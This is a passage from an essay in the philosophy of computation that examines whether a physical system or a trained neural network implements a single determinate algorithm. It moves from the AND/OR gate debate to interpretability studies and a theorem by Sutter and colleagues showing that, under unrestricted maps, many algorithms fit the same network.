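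The condition seems to exclude both groupings of the three-range gate. Suppose low and middle voltages both count as 0, so that the gate would compute AND. An output of 0 could then come from inputs of 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. But a low output voltage means both input voltages were low, so the inputs were 0 and 0. The voltage therefore carries more information about the computation than the 0 does. The OR grouping fails in a similar way, because a high output voltage means both inputs were 1, while an output of 1 leaves three possibilities. The condition therefore seems to leave only a function with three values.

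The same reasoning would exclude Chalmers's device that keeps a record of its inputs, because the record reveals the whole sequence of inputs and the automaton's current state usually doesn't. Anderson and Piccinini argue that their condition defeats triviality arguments in general, because those arguments rely on arbitrary groupings.

However, the condition doesn't determine whether the two-range gate computes AND or OR. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 leaves the amount of information unchanged, so either both descriptions meet the condition or neither does. Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* lists Anderson and Piccinini among the philosophers who deny that such labelling belongs to a computational theory.

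Anderson and Piccinini reserve the term "strong" for computational descriptions of systems that agents could use to compute with inputs of their choosing. A system can meet this condition without anyone actually using it. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski worried about mechanisms too large for any agent to manage. Replying in *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, Anderson and Piccinini agree that such a system would not be usable but say it could still implement a computation robustly.

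The hand-built network for the puzzle is a harder test. Suppose the vehicle for the algorithm's variable *B*₁ is the pair of activations *h*₁ and *h*₂. The network then fails the condition, because the activations depend on which of the first two inputs was larger and *B*₁ doesn't. On this reading, the network robustly implements only a more detailed algorithm, which distinguishes "equal", "first larger" and "second larger".

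But suppose the vehicle is the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂, which is all that the next row of units uses from these two activations. For inputs of 0 and 1, the sum carries exactly the information in *B*₁. Anderson and Piccinini allow a physical difference to matter to one computation but not to another, and they allow one robust computation to be embedded in a more detailed one. The network could therefore implement both algorithms. Their condition rules out many groupings without relying on an observer, but the dispute about permitted translations is still open because the algorithms a network implements under this condition depend on which combinations of activations may serve as vehicles.

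### One computation with two names

Joe Dewhurst thinks the gate performs the same computation whether people call it AND or OR, so there is no need to choose between them. As Fresco explains Dewhurst's view, a complete computational description specifies a system's digits, the units that process them, and how inputs lead to outputs. For the two-range gate, these are low and high voltage, one processing unit, and the table of voltages. "AND" and "OR" are logical descriptions that people add, perhaps because of what the voltages mean to them. Ma and Kanai make a related point about transistors. Whether a voltage opens or closes a gate or drives another transistor depends on the device, not on how people label it.

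Dewhurst identifies digits by their physical properties. A serious objection, from Shagrir, is that physically different machines that we count as computing the same function would no longer be computationally equivalent. Fresco compares an electrical gate with a hydraulic one, in which a flow of 0.1–0.5 litres per second counts as low and 1–1.5 litres per second as high. We would ordinarily say that both could compute AND, but the electrical gate's table lists voltages and the hydraulic gate's lists flows of water. Even two gates in the same phone, made to the same design, differ slightly in their voltages.

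Dewhurst acknowledges the problem but is "unsure how a proponent of the mechanistic account ought best to respond". He suggests that it affects mechanistic explanation in general, since no two physical systems are alike in every respect. In practice, experts decide which properties are relevant to what they want to explain, and two systems count as equivalent if they share those properties.

Shagrir answers with the example of a metal bar and a wooden bar at the same temperature. A physicist can treat them as equivalent because temperature is one of many physical properties, and the bars share it. But it isn't clear which computational property two different machines could share on Dewhurst's account. If a system's only computational property is its full physical table, the machines have no computational property in common. If computing AND is also a computational property they can share,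 Dewhurst has to accept that AND can individuate a computation.

This answer seems right as long as the digits are particular voltages. The problem with it is especially clear for neural networks. People can run the same trained weights on two kinds of chip, and Dewhurst would have to say that the two machines perform different computations. Researchers who claim that a network compares two pairs are talking about the weights, and don't expect their claim to become false when the network moves to new hardware. If experts choose the relevant properties instead, the network can keep its algorithm, but what counts as the same algorithm then depends partly on what the experts want to explain.

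### Classes of states that a device treats alike

Coelho Mollo agrees with Dewhurst about AND and OR but identifies digits differently. On his view, two physical states belong to the same class if the whole device responds to them in the same way. One gate might use the ranges 1–3 V and 4–6 V, another might use 2–4 V and 5–7 V, and a third might use water. If the first class is A and the second is B, all three could have the same functional profile, in which the output is B when both inputs are B, and A otherwise.

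The letters are arbitrary, so swapping them doesn't change the computation. Coelho Mollo calls this functional individuation. Mechanisms matter when we ask how a particular device implements the functional profile, for instance with transistors or valves.

Fuentes objects that an arrangement of logic gates is already a mechanism, though an abstract one. A diagram of the connections between neurons can explain some of what a brain does even if it leaves out the neurons' size and shape. He proposes that two abstract mechanisms are the same if they have the same basic components, with the same activities and interactions. This would distinguish algorithms that have the same inputs and outputs but different steps, which a single table for a whole device can't do. Coelho Mollo could draw the same distinction by giving a table for each component.

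Fresco suspects that we put 1.32 V and 2.31 V in the same class because we have already decided that the gate computes AND. But an engineer who had never heard of AND could discover that the gate responds to both voltages in the same way by varying one input and watching the output. The engineer would only need to know in advance which differences in the output to look for.

Shagrir's objection concerns devices with different numbers of classes. He counts his two adding machines as computationally equivalent, though only one has three-range gates. For Coelho Mollo, a device with three ranges never performs the same computation as a device with two. He says this is "as it should be", because the three-range device is more versatile, but he allows that the two might still share a logical function.

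Both philosophers can therefore agree that the two machines add and that one has a richer profile. They disagree about which of these facts to call "computation". Shagrir's usage fits scientific practice better. Scientists explain how an animal keeps track of its eye position by saying that a network in its brain performs integration. They regard this as a computational explanation whatever other functions the network could serve, whereas Coelho Mollo would have to call it something else.

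The number of classes is a more serious problem for trained networks, because activations vary almost continuously. Changing an activation from 0.30 to 0.31 usually changes the network's output a little. If every such change counts, nearly every activation is in a class of its own, and the only algorithm left is the network's full arithmetic. If only the final answer counts, 0.30 and 0.31 can belong to the same class, and the three-step algorithm for the puzzle becomes a possible description of the network. For Coelho Mollo, the behaviour we want to explain determines which differences matter. When the system has a function, an observer need not choose that behaviour. For a network with no settled purpose, a researcher would have to choose it, and the choice would depend on the researcher's interests.

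Once we settle the classes, some apparent rivals are the same algorithm. Exchanging "same" and "different" for both pairs in the puzzle only renames the classes. Similarly, in the small network trained on XOR, "*u* computes OR" and "*u* computes AND" describe one computation under opposite labels. An algorithm that stores the identity of the first object is a real rival because it groups the network's states differently.

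### Functions that reach into the environment

Fresco wants to count AND and OR as different computations without appealing to meaning. He separates two distinctions that are easy to confuse. Individuation is narrow if it depends only on what is inside a system, and wide otherwise. It is short-arm if a computation's inputs and outputs must be inside the system, and long-arm if they can be things in the world. Piccinini's account is wide but short-arm. On Fresco's long-arm account, the input to a computation in an animal's brain can be a seed, not just the light it reflects onto the animal's eye.

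His main example is an imagined circuit in the brains of two rodents. One input comes from orexin, a hormone that signals hunger, and the other from the visual system, which signals nearby food. The output can send the animal to look for food. A hopping mouse may gain energy on average only if it searches when it is hungry and can see food, so its circuit would have the function of computing AND. A golden hamster carries food in its cheek pouches and hoards more after a shortage. It may benefit from searching when either signal is present, so its circuit would compute OR.

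As Fresco describes the circuits, however, they behave differently. A hunger signal without any visible food produces a command in the hamster but not in the mouse. An observer could therefore tell the circuits apart by measuring only their signals, without considering the environment. The example would be closer to the AND/OR gate if the signals were reversed in one animal. Suppose a high output requires two high inputs in both animals. In the mouse, hunger and visible food each raise one input, and a high output starts the search. In the hamster, they each lower one input, and a low output starts the search. The circuits would then be physically alike, and only their connections to the rest of the animal and its surroundings would distinguish them.

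Fresco also offers a partial answer to Shagrir's example of an arm with three kinds of movement. He imagines a howler monkey that can stay on the ground, climb partway up a tree to eat leaves, or climb to the canopy, where most of the ripe fruit is. It stays on the ground only if it isn't hungry and the tree has little to eat. Fresco says that the system computes OR, because both kinds of climb count as movement towards food. He admits that his table of inputs and movements doesn't fit real monkeys perfectly. For instance, in the table a monkey that isn't hungry climbs partway up a tree with plenty of fruit, even though most of the fruit would be at the top.

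The example doesn't fully answer Shagrir. The system computes OR if we group the monkey's behaviour by whether it gets any food, but AND if we group it by whether the monkey reaches the canopy. Both outcomes could have helped the monkey's ancestors survive. The environment determines a single grouping only if the system has just one of these functions, and it may have both. In that case, both descriptions are true, and no observer created either.

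Shagrir could say that a circuit whose function is to respond to seeds already represents seeds, and that Fresco's view is therefore semantic. Fresco replies that this depends on the theory of representation. Kim Sterelny, for example, requires a representing system to track the same thing through several cues. The rodent circuit detects food only by sight, so on that theory it could have a function without representing anything.

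Fresco leaves open how to apply his account to artificial systems. For networks, it seems to imply that the same weights can perform different computations in different settings. The network trained on XOR could compute XOR in a device that acts when two signals disagree, and XNOR in a device that acts when they agree. Which one it computed would depend on the device, not on an observer. But the surroundings affect a network mainly through its inputs and outputs. We can't tell from them whether the network stores the identity of the first object or compares the first pair, so the long-arm view would still have to identify inner steps by their causes and effects.

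### Mathematical content and everyday content

Frances Egan thinks that computations have content, but only mathematical content. Shagrir explains her view in terms of two mappings. Egan's realisation function groups a system's physical states into vehicles, and her interpretation function labels those vehicles with mathematical values. Egan calls any further content, such as an edge or an apple, a gloss. It may be useful for describing the system, but it doesn't determine which computation the system performs.

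For example, one network in the brain receives signals about eye velocity and produces signals about eye position. It computes an integral, since adding up velocity over time gives the change in position. Egan counts the integral as part of the computational theory and the fact that it concerns eyes as part of the gloss. A similar network could perform the same computation on some other quantity.

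Shagrir objects that everyday content can determine the mathematical function. He describes two ways of connecting the same gate to an arm with a pressure sensor on each side of its gripping surface. The gate's output is low only when both inputs are low. In the first arrangement, a pressed sensor sends a high voltage, and in the second it sends a low one.

| Sensors pressed | First arrangement: inputs → output | Arm | Second arrangement: inputs → output | Arm |
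|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | low, low → low | still | high, high → high | still |
| one | high, low → high | moves | low, high → high | still |
| both | high, high → high | moves | low, low → low | moves |

The gate is the same in both arrangements, but OR seems to explain the movement in the first and AND the movement in the second. Shagrir says the difference is in what the voltages represent, since high voltage means pressure in one case and low voltage means pressure in the other. Each interpretation explains the arm's behaviour in one of the arrangements, so Egan's reason for dismissing some strange interpretations of physical systems, that they explain nothing, doesn't apply here.

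Shagrir also thinks that Egan can't follow Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo in leaving the labels out. If a computational theory doesn't distinguish AND from OR, the mathematical content is as much a gloss as the everyday content.

In *Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan argues that the gate's response to any given voltage depends on its internal causal organisation. The difference between the two cases does involve facts outside the gate, but she says these facts are about causes, not representation. She thinks the device's computational description is determinate once we have specified how it behaves under different voltages. People may then say that a voltage represents pressure, but this explains neither the device's behaviour nor its computational identity.

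Egan is right that the example doesn't require representation. We can explain both movements by saying which voltage a pressed sensor sends and which output moves the arm. But this explanation doesn't use 0 or 1 either, so Shagrir can still object that mathematical content is a gloss too. We could also describe the first arrangement with AND, by saying that the arm stays still only if both sensors are unpressed. As with the lamp on the staircase, either word describes the same dependence. Egan may have to accept that a computation's mathematical content is fixed only up to this kind of relabelling.

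Egan's distinction can be applied to trained networks to separate claims that depend on everyday meaning from those that don't, much as Rescorla's account does. Two networks would run the same algorithm if their vehicles had the same mathematical organisation, and observers could choose the gloss without changing the algorithm. But Egan still needs to explain which groupings of activations are real vehicles, since a different grouping can give a different mathematical function.

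### Ways of regarding a system

André Curtis-Trudel argued for determinacy in *The Determinacy of Computation* (2022). Shagrir classes that paper with views that appeal to an explanatory perspective. In *Computation in Context* (2024), Curtis-Trudel argues that computational descriptions need not be trivial even if every system implements every computation. On his view, people always describe a system relative to a way of regarding it that the context makes salient.

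*Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism*, a commentary on Anderson and Piccinini's book, uses an example from the logician Gottlob Frege to explain how a computational description could be determinate once the context has settled how we are regarding the system. The same pile of cardboard is fifty-two cards and one deck. With stranger concepts we could give almost any number, but this doesn't make counting trivial. If someone asks how many cards there are, the answer is fifty-two, not one, because the question specifies that we are counting cards.

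Anderson and Piccinini reply that a concept doesn't always determine how many things there are to count. If someone arranges a thousand cat statues in the shape of a cat, the concept "cat statue" fits both the whole and each of its thousand parts. They say that a count is relative to a partition, a division of the whole into parts, and that each partition has exactly one number of parts. They also argue that the groupings in triviality arguments are unlike ordinary counts, because those groupings capture nothing about a system's physical structure or how it changes. But they agree that a system need not have a unique computational description.

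Curtis-Trudel would rather ask which ways of regarding systems serve scientific purposes than look for a single test of what computes. A researcher might allow only linear translations and ask whether the puzzle network compares both pairs. The weights determine the answer. Another might allow every reversible translation and find that the network implements all three rival algorithms. On Curtis-Trudel's approach, both answers can be correct, because what counts as one algorithm depends on the question each researcher asks.

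This leaves people with more choice than the other non-semantic views do, and what they choose depends on their interests. But whether a network passes a test under linear translations doesn't depend on anyone running the test, just as a pack contains fifty-two cards even if nobody counts them. A researcher could still choose a way of describing the network because it yields a favourite algorithm. Curtis-Trudel says that there can be principled reasons for preferring one kind of description to another. The explanation can tell us something about the network only if those reasons don't include getting the algorithm the researcher hoped to find.

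## Whether a network's causal structure singles out one algorithm

Most of the views described so far rely on causal structure to choose between algorithms that differ only in their inner steps. If a network's causal structure fits several algorithms equally well, these views need something more to determine which one the network runs. Experiments on very small networks suggest that this happens often, and the theorem by Sutter and colleagues about unlimited translations makes the problem worse.

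### Counting the explanations of very small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the tests researchers use to judge explanations of a network rule out all but one. They trained tiny networks on logic gates such as XOR so that they could list candidate explanations and test each one.

Researchers look for explanations in two main ways. Some first find a circuit, a part of the network that produces the right answers by itself, and then work out what each unit in it does. Others start with an algorithm and search the network for places that could hold its variables. Méloux and colleagues tried both methods on a network that had learned XOR perfectly. The network had two inputs, two layers of three units each, and one output.

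With the first method, they ran every possible circuit on its own, with all the other units and connections deleted. Of these, 85 made no mistakes. They then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate by drawing a boundary between activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1. The 85 perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

With the second method, they tested only two algorithms for XOR, by swapping in values from other inputs. They called a mapping perfect if the network and the algorithm agreed after every swap. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. (They counted only minimal mappings, a condition that removes those contained in others.)

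The number of explanations grew quickly when the experiment was repeated on larger networks. The medians below leave out networks for which no explanation was found.

| Units in each hidden layer | Median number of circuit interpretations | Median number of perfect mappings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

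The researchers trained networks of a fixed size on up to six gates at once. The number of explanations dropped significantly between one gate and four, then showed no further significant change. The researchers had expected a drop because a network with several tasks has fewer units to spare for each. A language model is vastly larger than these networks but also learns vastly more tasks, so we can't infer how many explanations it would have from the trends with size and number of tasks.

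A result from a larger network suggests that size alone doesn't remove the problem. The researchers trained the network to distinguish handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s, then examined its last few layers, which had only three units each. They found 3,209 circuits in those layers that reproduced the output. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits.

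### Groupings, labels and untested cases

The AND/OR gate was ambiguous because the labels 0 and 1 could be exchanged. Méloux and colleagues ruled out such exchanges when they counted a circuit's interpretations, by always assigning 1 to the higher activations. The large numbers of interpretations they found must therefore have other sources, one of which is grouping.

An appendix to the paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. One unit in the circuit's second layer has three levels of activation, and the interpretations place the boundary between logical 0 and 1 at either 0.777 or 0.987.

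| Inputs | Unit's activation | Value with a boundary of 0.777 | Value with a boundary of 0.987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 1 | lowest | 0 | 0 |
| both 0 | middle | 1 | 0 |
| different | highest | 1 | 1 |

With the lower boundary, the unit computes NAND, which is true unless both inputs are true. With the higher boundary, it computes XOR, so it already holds the final answer. Philosophers invented gates with three voltage ranges to show that the function a device computes can depend on where the boundary is drawn, and ordinary training produced such a gate here.

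But intervening on the circuit would rule out some of the 24 interpretations. In one, the output copies this unit and ignores its neighbour, while in another it ignores this unit and reverses its neighbour. Overwriting the two units one at a time would refute at least one of these interpretations, because they disagree about which unit the output depends on. The search accepted both because it checked each gate only against activations that occur on ordinary inputs. Putnam's mapping for the rock had the same weakness, so Chalmers could probably dismiss many of the 45,543 interpretations.

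The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they passed a test that used swaps. But many of them place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. In one batch of small networks, an average of 2.7 algorithms passed the test, each with about three mappings. Some of those algorithms may also be duplicates. Four of the 56 formulas tested on the XOR network in the appendix passed. These four form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair use the same units and differ only in which activations of some units count as 1. That leaves two algorithms, one of which computes XOR and then runs a further check that never changes the answer.

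Méloux and colleagues call explanations incompatible if they name different algorithms for the same behaviour, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations that are incompatible in this sense can both be true. For example, if a network stores the same information in two units, two researchers who each find it in a different unit are both right. They disagree only if each claims that no other unit stores it.

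### A theorem about all algorithms for a task

Although several algorithms fitted the XOR network in the appendix, 52 of the 56 formulas failed. The researchers had allowed only simple mappings, in which a variable corresponds to a unit or a set of units. With more powerful alignment maps, even this much selectivity disappears. Sutter and colleagues proved that an algorithm fits a network under some reversible recoding of the network's layers if five assumptions hold:

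1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some activations in that layer would make the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is big enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit left over in every layer.
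5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

An algorithm "fits" the network here if the two agree on ordinary runs and after every swap that uses values some input or earlier swap can produce. None of the theorem's assumptions concern how the network reaches its answers, so the theorem applies equally to all three algorithms for the puzzle about pairs.

Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable for real networks. They prove that the second almost always holds for untrained transformers, the networks behind modern language models. They accept that the third can fail, since some language models may be unable to produce some words in their vocabulary, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

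### How the proof works

The proof uses the fact that one real number can carry unlimited information. Each input produces its own pattern of activations in a layer, and the recoding gives every pattern new coordinates. Because the inputs form a list, we can choose the coordinates so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. Anyone who knows the algorithm can then use a single coordinate to work out the value of any of its variables for that input. We can therefore choose any coordinate as the place where the network stores "the first pair matches".

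The swaps require a second step. Suppose a layer has only two coordinates, which are (0.17, 0.58) when the network runs on A, B, C, C and (0.42, 0.91) when it runs on D, D, E, F. Copying the first coordinate from the second run into the first gives (0.42, 0.58). No undisturbed run produces this combination, because 0.42 occurs only on D, D, E, F and 0.58 only on A, B, C, C. The recoding has to turn the combination back into activations before the network can continue, but nothing so far determines which activations.

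The activations in the proof are chosen to suit the algorithm. The number 0.42 identifies D, D, E, F, whose first pair matches, and 0.58 identifies A, B, C, C, whose second pair matches. An algorithm that compares both pairs would therefore answer True for the combination (0.42, 0.58). By the third assumption, some activations make the rest of the network answer True, so the recoding turns the combination into those. A different recoding fits the rival algorithm that stores the first object, by turning the same combination into activations that make the network answer False.

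To stay reversible, the recoding must assign different activations to each combination. There are always enough activations, because uncountably many lead to any given answer and there are only countably many combinations. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer, and each layer's leftover unit preserves the record of the original input.

The recoding compares the pairs, and the network only has to produce the answer the recoding selects. The translation between *M*\* and *M* did the same on a small scale.

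Strictly speaking, the theorem applies only to an idealised network whose activations have unlimited precision. A computer stores each activation in a fixed number of bits, so no single activation can identify infinitely many inputs. This matters little for experiments with a limited set of inputs, because a few stored activations have more than enough bits to distinguish them all.

### High scores for untrained networks

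Sutter and colleagues next tested whether they could find such maps in practice, using three kinds. The simplest assigns units to variables without changing the activations. The linear maps rotate or reflect the activations, as in the original experiments on the puzzle network. The most powerful maps are reversible neural networks. The researchers fitted each map to an algorithm's answers, as in those experiments, and then measured interchange intervention accuracy on new swaps.

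They first trained a three-layer network on the puzzle about pairs. With linear maps, scores fell sharply in the third layer for both the algorithm that compares both pairs and the one that starts with only the first pair. With the most powerful maps, both algorithms scored close to 100 per cent in every layer. A researcher who used linear maps might have concluded that the network no longer keeps these variables separate in its third layer, but the results with the most powerful maps don't support that conclusion.

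The algorithm that stores the first object scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map, no better than chance. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, so this result doesn't contradict it. Further experiments suggested that the activations contained the first object's identity but that the maps were not powerful enough to use it. A low score can therefore occur because the map is too weak or because the network doesn't run the algorithm.

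The researchers also tested networks whose weights were still random. These networks could not solve the puzzle, but the most complex maps between them and the algorithm that compares both pairs scored over 80 per cent. As training went on, simpler maps gradually scored higher.

The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Changing this variable should change the answer to "Kristi".

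Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the powerful maps fitted the algorithm to models of all four sizes, and fitted it perfectly when the weights were random. For the two smaller models, the fit was slightly worse after full training than before it.

In the largest model, the scores clearly depended on the complexity of the map. The model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training. A map with eight layers scored nearly 100 per cent at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later. A linear map came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained model, and its scores followed the model's own performance.

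### Why a map can succeed when the network fails

The theorem doesn't cover random networks, because they don't give the right answers, but its proof helps explain their high scores. On an undisturbed run, the map turns the activations into coordinates and back, which leaves the activations unchanged, so it can't correct a wrong answer. The theorem therefore has to assume that the network solves the task. After a swap, the coordinates form a new combination, which the map can turn into whatever activations produce the answer the algorithm requires.

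A random network can have everything such a map needs, because its activations still contain information about the input and some activations lead to each answer. The map learns the task when researchers fit it to examples that include the correct answers. A high score then reflects what the map has learned, and the network contributes little beyond encoding the input and producing an output.

This explanation fits another of Sutter and colleagues' experiments. When they fitted a map with one set of names and tested it with different names, it scored poorly. A map that had only learned which activations produce "Juana" and "Kristi" would fail this way, because it would not have learned which activations produce a new name.

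The theorem does not guarantee that researchers can learn a perfect map from a limited number of examples, or that such a map would work on unfamiliar inputs. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this and call the construction in their proof extreme overfitting, because it memorises its cases without capturing a general pattern. But some of their learned maps did more than memorise, since they worked on new swaps as long as the names were familiar. A test on new examples can therefore mislead if those examples are too similar to the old ones.

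### Accepting every map for the sake of control

Geiger, Harding and Icard treat the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's triviality argument, but they are still inclined to permit every reversible translation. They expect a causal explanation to provide control and answers to what-if questions, and a perfect translation provides both for the behaviour it covers. They suggest we could even read the proof as a recipe for controlling a network according to any suitable algorithm.

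On their view, the network may therefore implement all three algorithms for the puzzle. The further question is which one gives the best explanation.

They also suggest that the theorem is less of a problem in practice, because the interventions "could not even be learned using multi-layered reversible neural networks". This does not match what Sutter and colleagues reported. Their reversible networks failed for the algorithm that stores the first object, and their maps for language models failed on unfamiliar names. But they reached nearly perfect scores for the other two algorithms on the trained puzzle network, and perfect scores on random language models. The difficulty of learning a map therefore prevents the problem for only some algorithmic explanations.

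The argument from control is also weaker than it looks. Suppose someone works out a sum in their head and then sets a row of lamps to show the answer. They could make the lamps behave as if the sum had been done by carrying digits or by counting on fingers, and could say what the lamps would show if one of the digits had been different. The person controls the lamps perfectly, but the lamps don't carry out either method. The recoding in the proof controls a network in much the same way, because it computes the algorithm's answer and then finds activations that produce it.

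Geiger, Harding and Icard could reply that the lamps do implement both methods under their definition, and that our reluctance to say so reflects a demand for a better explanation. That is consistent, but it makes "implements" mean very little. When researchers say that a network compares both pairs, they usually mean that the network itself does the comparing. The definition doesn't capture that claim, because it can be met even when the translation does all the comparing.

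### How an analyst's choices change the circuit

Choices other than the class of permitted maps can also affect an explanation. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much such choices, when reasonable, change the circuits researchers find in a language model. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their systems' general logic, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would produce the same account.

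The study uses GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and the same kind of sentence about one person giving something to another. Software for finding circuits estimates how much each connection in the model contributes to the behaviour, then keeps the most important ones. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to estimate the contributions, what to substitute for the deleted parts, how to measure a circuit's success, and how large a circuit to keep. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

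Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and which layers mattered most. Two statements chosen at random differed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, supported by 41.1 per cent of the circuits, was that the behaviour was due mainly to the early layers. The next most common, supported by 28.5 per cent, was that it was due mainly to the late layers.

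The circuits also overlapped little, with half of all pairs sharing no more than about 4 per cent of their combined connections. Their results seemed to differ too, because whether one circuit got a sentence right was almost unrelated to whether another did.

Fixing one choice at a time did little to reduce the disagreement. The measure of success mattered most, but even when analysts agreed on it, their statements differed 59.4 per cent of the time. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27.1 per cent.

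Méloux and colleagues counted only circuits that made no mistakes, but many of Mahale's circuits performed badly, so these numbers do not mean that the model has thousands of equally good explanations. The smallest of Mahale's circuits contained 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits at the low end were right only about half the time. At the two largest sizes, all the statements agreed. Disagreement was also lower among circuits of the same size (27.5 per cent) than among random sets of connections (42.3 per cent). The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale had not run a planned test on a second model when the paper appeared in August 2026.

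Some of the disagreement may also be only apparent. One analyst might replace the activations of part of a network with their average, while another replaces them with activations from an altered sentence. They are testing different changes, so both can get correct results. But if one reports that "this behaviour depends mainly on the early layers" without saying which change they made, the claim can seem to conflict with one about the late layers even when the full findings are consistent.

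### Whether fitting under linear maps is an objective fact

A passenger who walks forward on a train may move at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. We can choose which speed to report, but not what either speed is. Similarly, once researchers decide to allow only linear alignment maps, the network's weights determine whether an algorithm fits. Researchers can be wrong about whether it fits, because a computer search can miss a map that exists.

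One objection is that this kind of objectivity is too easy to achieve. It is also objective that Putnam's rock alternates between A and B under Putnam's grouping, and that every suitable network fits every algorithm for its task under unlimited maps. These claims are all objective, but they differ in how much they rule out. The claim about unlimited maps follows from the theorem's five assumptions, so we can't use it to learn how one network's method differs from another's. The claim about linear maps rules out more because it can be false, as it was for the largest Pythia model before training.

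Sutter and colleagues found that even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself. Researchers can judge how much evidence a good score provides about a network by comparing it with the score that the same kind of map reaches on a network with random weights.

Another objection is that "linear" depends on how we describe the network. Someone could rewrite a network to store the cube of each activation and take the cube root at the start of the next layer, without changing its outputs. But a map that is linear in the new numbers is generally not linear in the old ones, so an algorithm might fit one version under linear maps and not the other. Anyone making the claim must therefore specify which numbers the map acts on, such as the activations that the original network multiplies by its weights. The truth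 of the claim then no longer depends on how anyone describes the network.

Researchers often make a stronger claim, however. Without mentioning maps, they say that the network compares both pairs and doesn't store the first object. The evidence supports this contrast under linear maps, but the theorem implies that both algorithms fit if the maps are unlimited. If nothing in the network, its history or its surroundings makes linear maps the right ones to use, then the unqualified contrast is true only given somebody's choice of maps, so it is observer-relative in the strict sense. The claim that the contrast holds under linear maps would still be objective.

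A researcher could respond by always specifying the class of maps, just as a physicist specifies the frame of reference for a speed. A passenger's speed depends on the frame, but physicists don't conclude that motion is a matter of opinion. However, a researcher who responds this way can't say that the network runs one particular algorithm regardless of the maps chosen, unless there is an independent reason to prefer some maps.

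Even if researchers agreed on which mappings to allow, more than one algorithm might still fit a network. Méloux and colleagues used very restricted mappings, and more than one algorithm still fit most of their networks. In such cases, the claims that different algorithms fit can all be true, and researchers' interests may determine which one they report.

Some of the algorithms that fit the same network are compatible with each other. For example, a network that compares both pairs also passes the test for an algorithm that computes whether the first pair matches and leaves everything else to the last step. That algorithm only omits one of the variables in the algorithm that compares both pairs.

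## When two descriptions of a network give the same algorithm

The descriptions "it sorts the list" and "it sorts the list by merging shorter sorted lists" can both be true of the same program, because the second only adds detail. Multiple true descriptions threaten the objectivity of algorithmic explanation only if they conflict.

Suppose two teachers each have four exam papers to put in alphabetical order, and the papers start in the order Diaz, Adams, Chen, Baker. One teacher takes the papers one at a time and inserts each in its place among those already in order. The other sorts the papers in pairs and then merges the pairs. Partway through, the teacher who merges has two sorted piles, one with Adams and Diaz and the other with Baker and Chen. The teacher who inserts never has these two piles, but at one point has Adams, Chen and Diaz in order with Baker still to come. "Inserts" and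 "merges" are therefore rival descriptions. "Merges, and takes from the left pile when two surnames are the same" is not a rival to "merges", because it only adds a detail.

Two algorithms for a network are likewise rivals if they disagree about what would happen when someone overwrites the same inner state.

### Whether "the same algorithm" has a precise meaning

The logician Richard Shore asked for a definition of "algorithm" precise enough to settle when two programs express the same one. He wanted an equivalence relation, which would sort all programs into separate groups, one for each algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argued in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no such definition exists.

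One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger. People now usually divide instead and keep the remainder. Another variant keeps the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller. For 48 and 18 that distance is 6, because the nearest multiple of 18 is 54.

| Version | Pairs of numbers it goes through | Result |
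|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 48, 18 → 30, 18 → 12, 18 → 12, 6 → 6, 6 | 6 |
| Division | 48, 18 → 18, 12 → 12, 6 | 6 |
| Nearest multiple | 48, 18 → 18, 6 | 6 |

People call all three versions Euclid's algorithm, although their intermediate values differ and the subtraction version takes longer. Blass and colleagues think competent people can reasonably disagree about whether they are the same algorithm. Describing the versions at a more basic level doesn't settle the question. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the first two versions in the table become a single program.

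One person's judgement can also vary with their purpose. Suppose one program's output is another program's input. A computer can store the whole intermediate result, or it can save memory by recomputing each character whenever the second program needs it, which takes longer. A programmer would regard these as different algorithms when writing for a small device, but might call the difference an implementation detail when memory and time are plentiful.

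Even for one person with one purpose, small differences between methods can add up to a large one. Blass sorts his students' exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion, and then merging the stacks. Slightly changing the stack size doesn't seem to make a new algorithm. But the method is pure merging when each stack holds one paper, and pure insertion when a single stack holds them all. Equivalence relations are transitive, so if every small change preserved the algorithm, merging and insertion would be the same algorithm.

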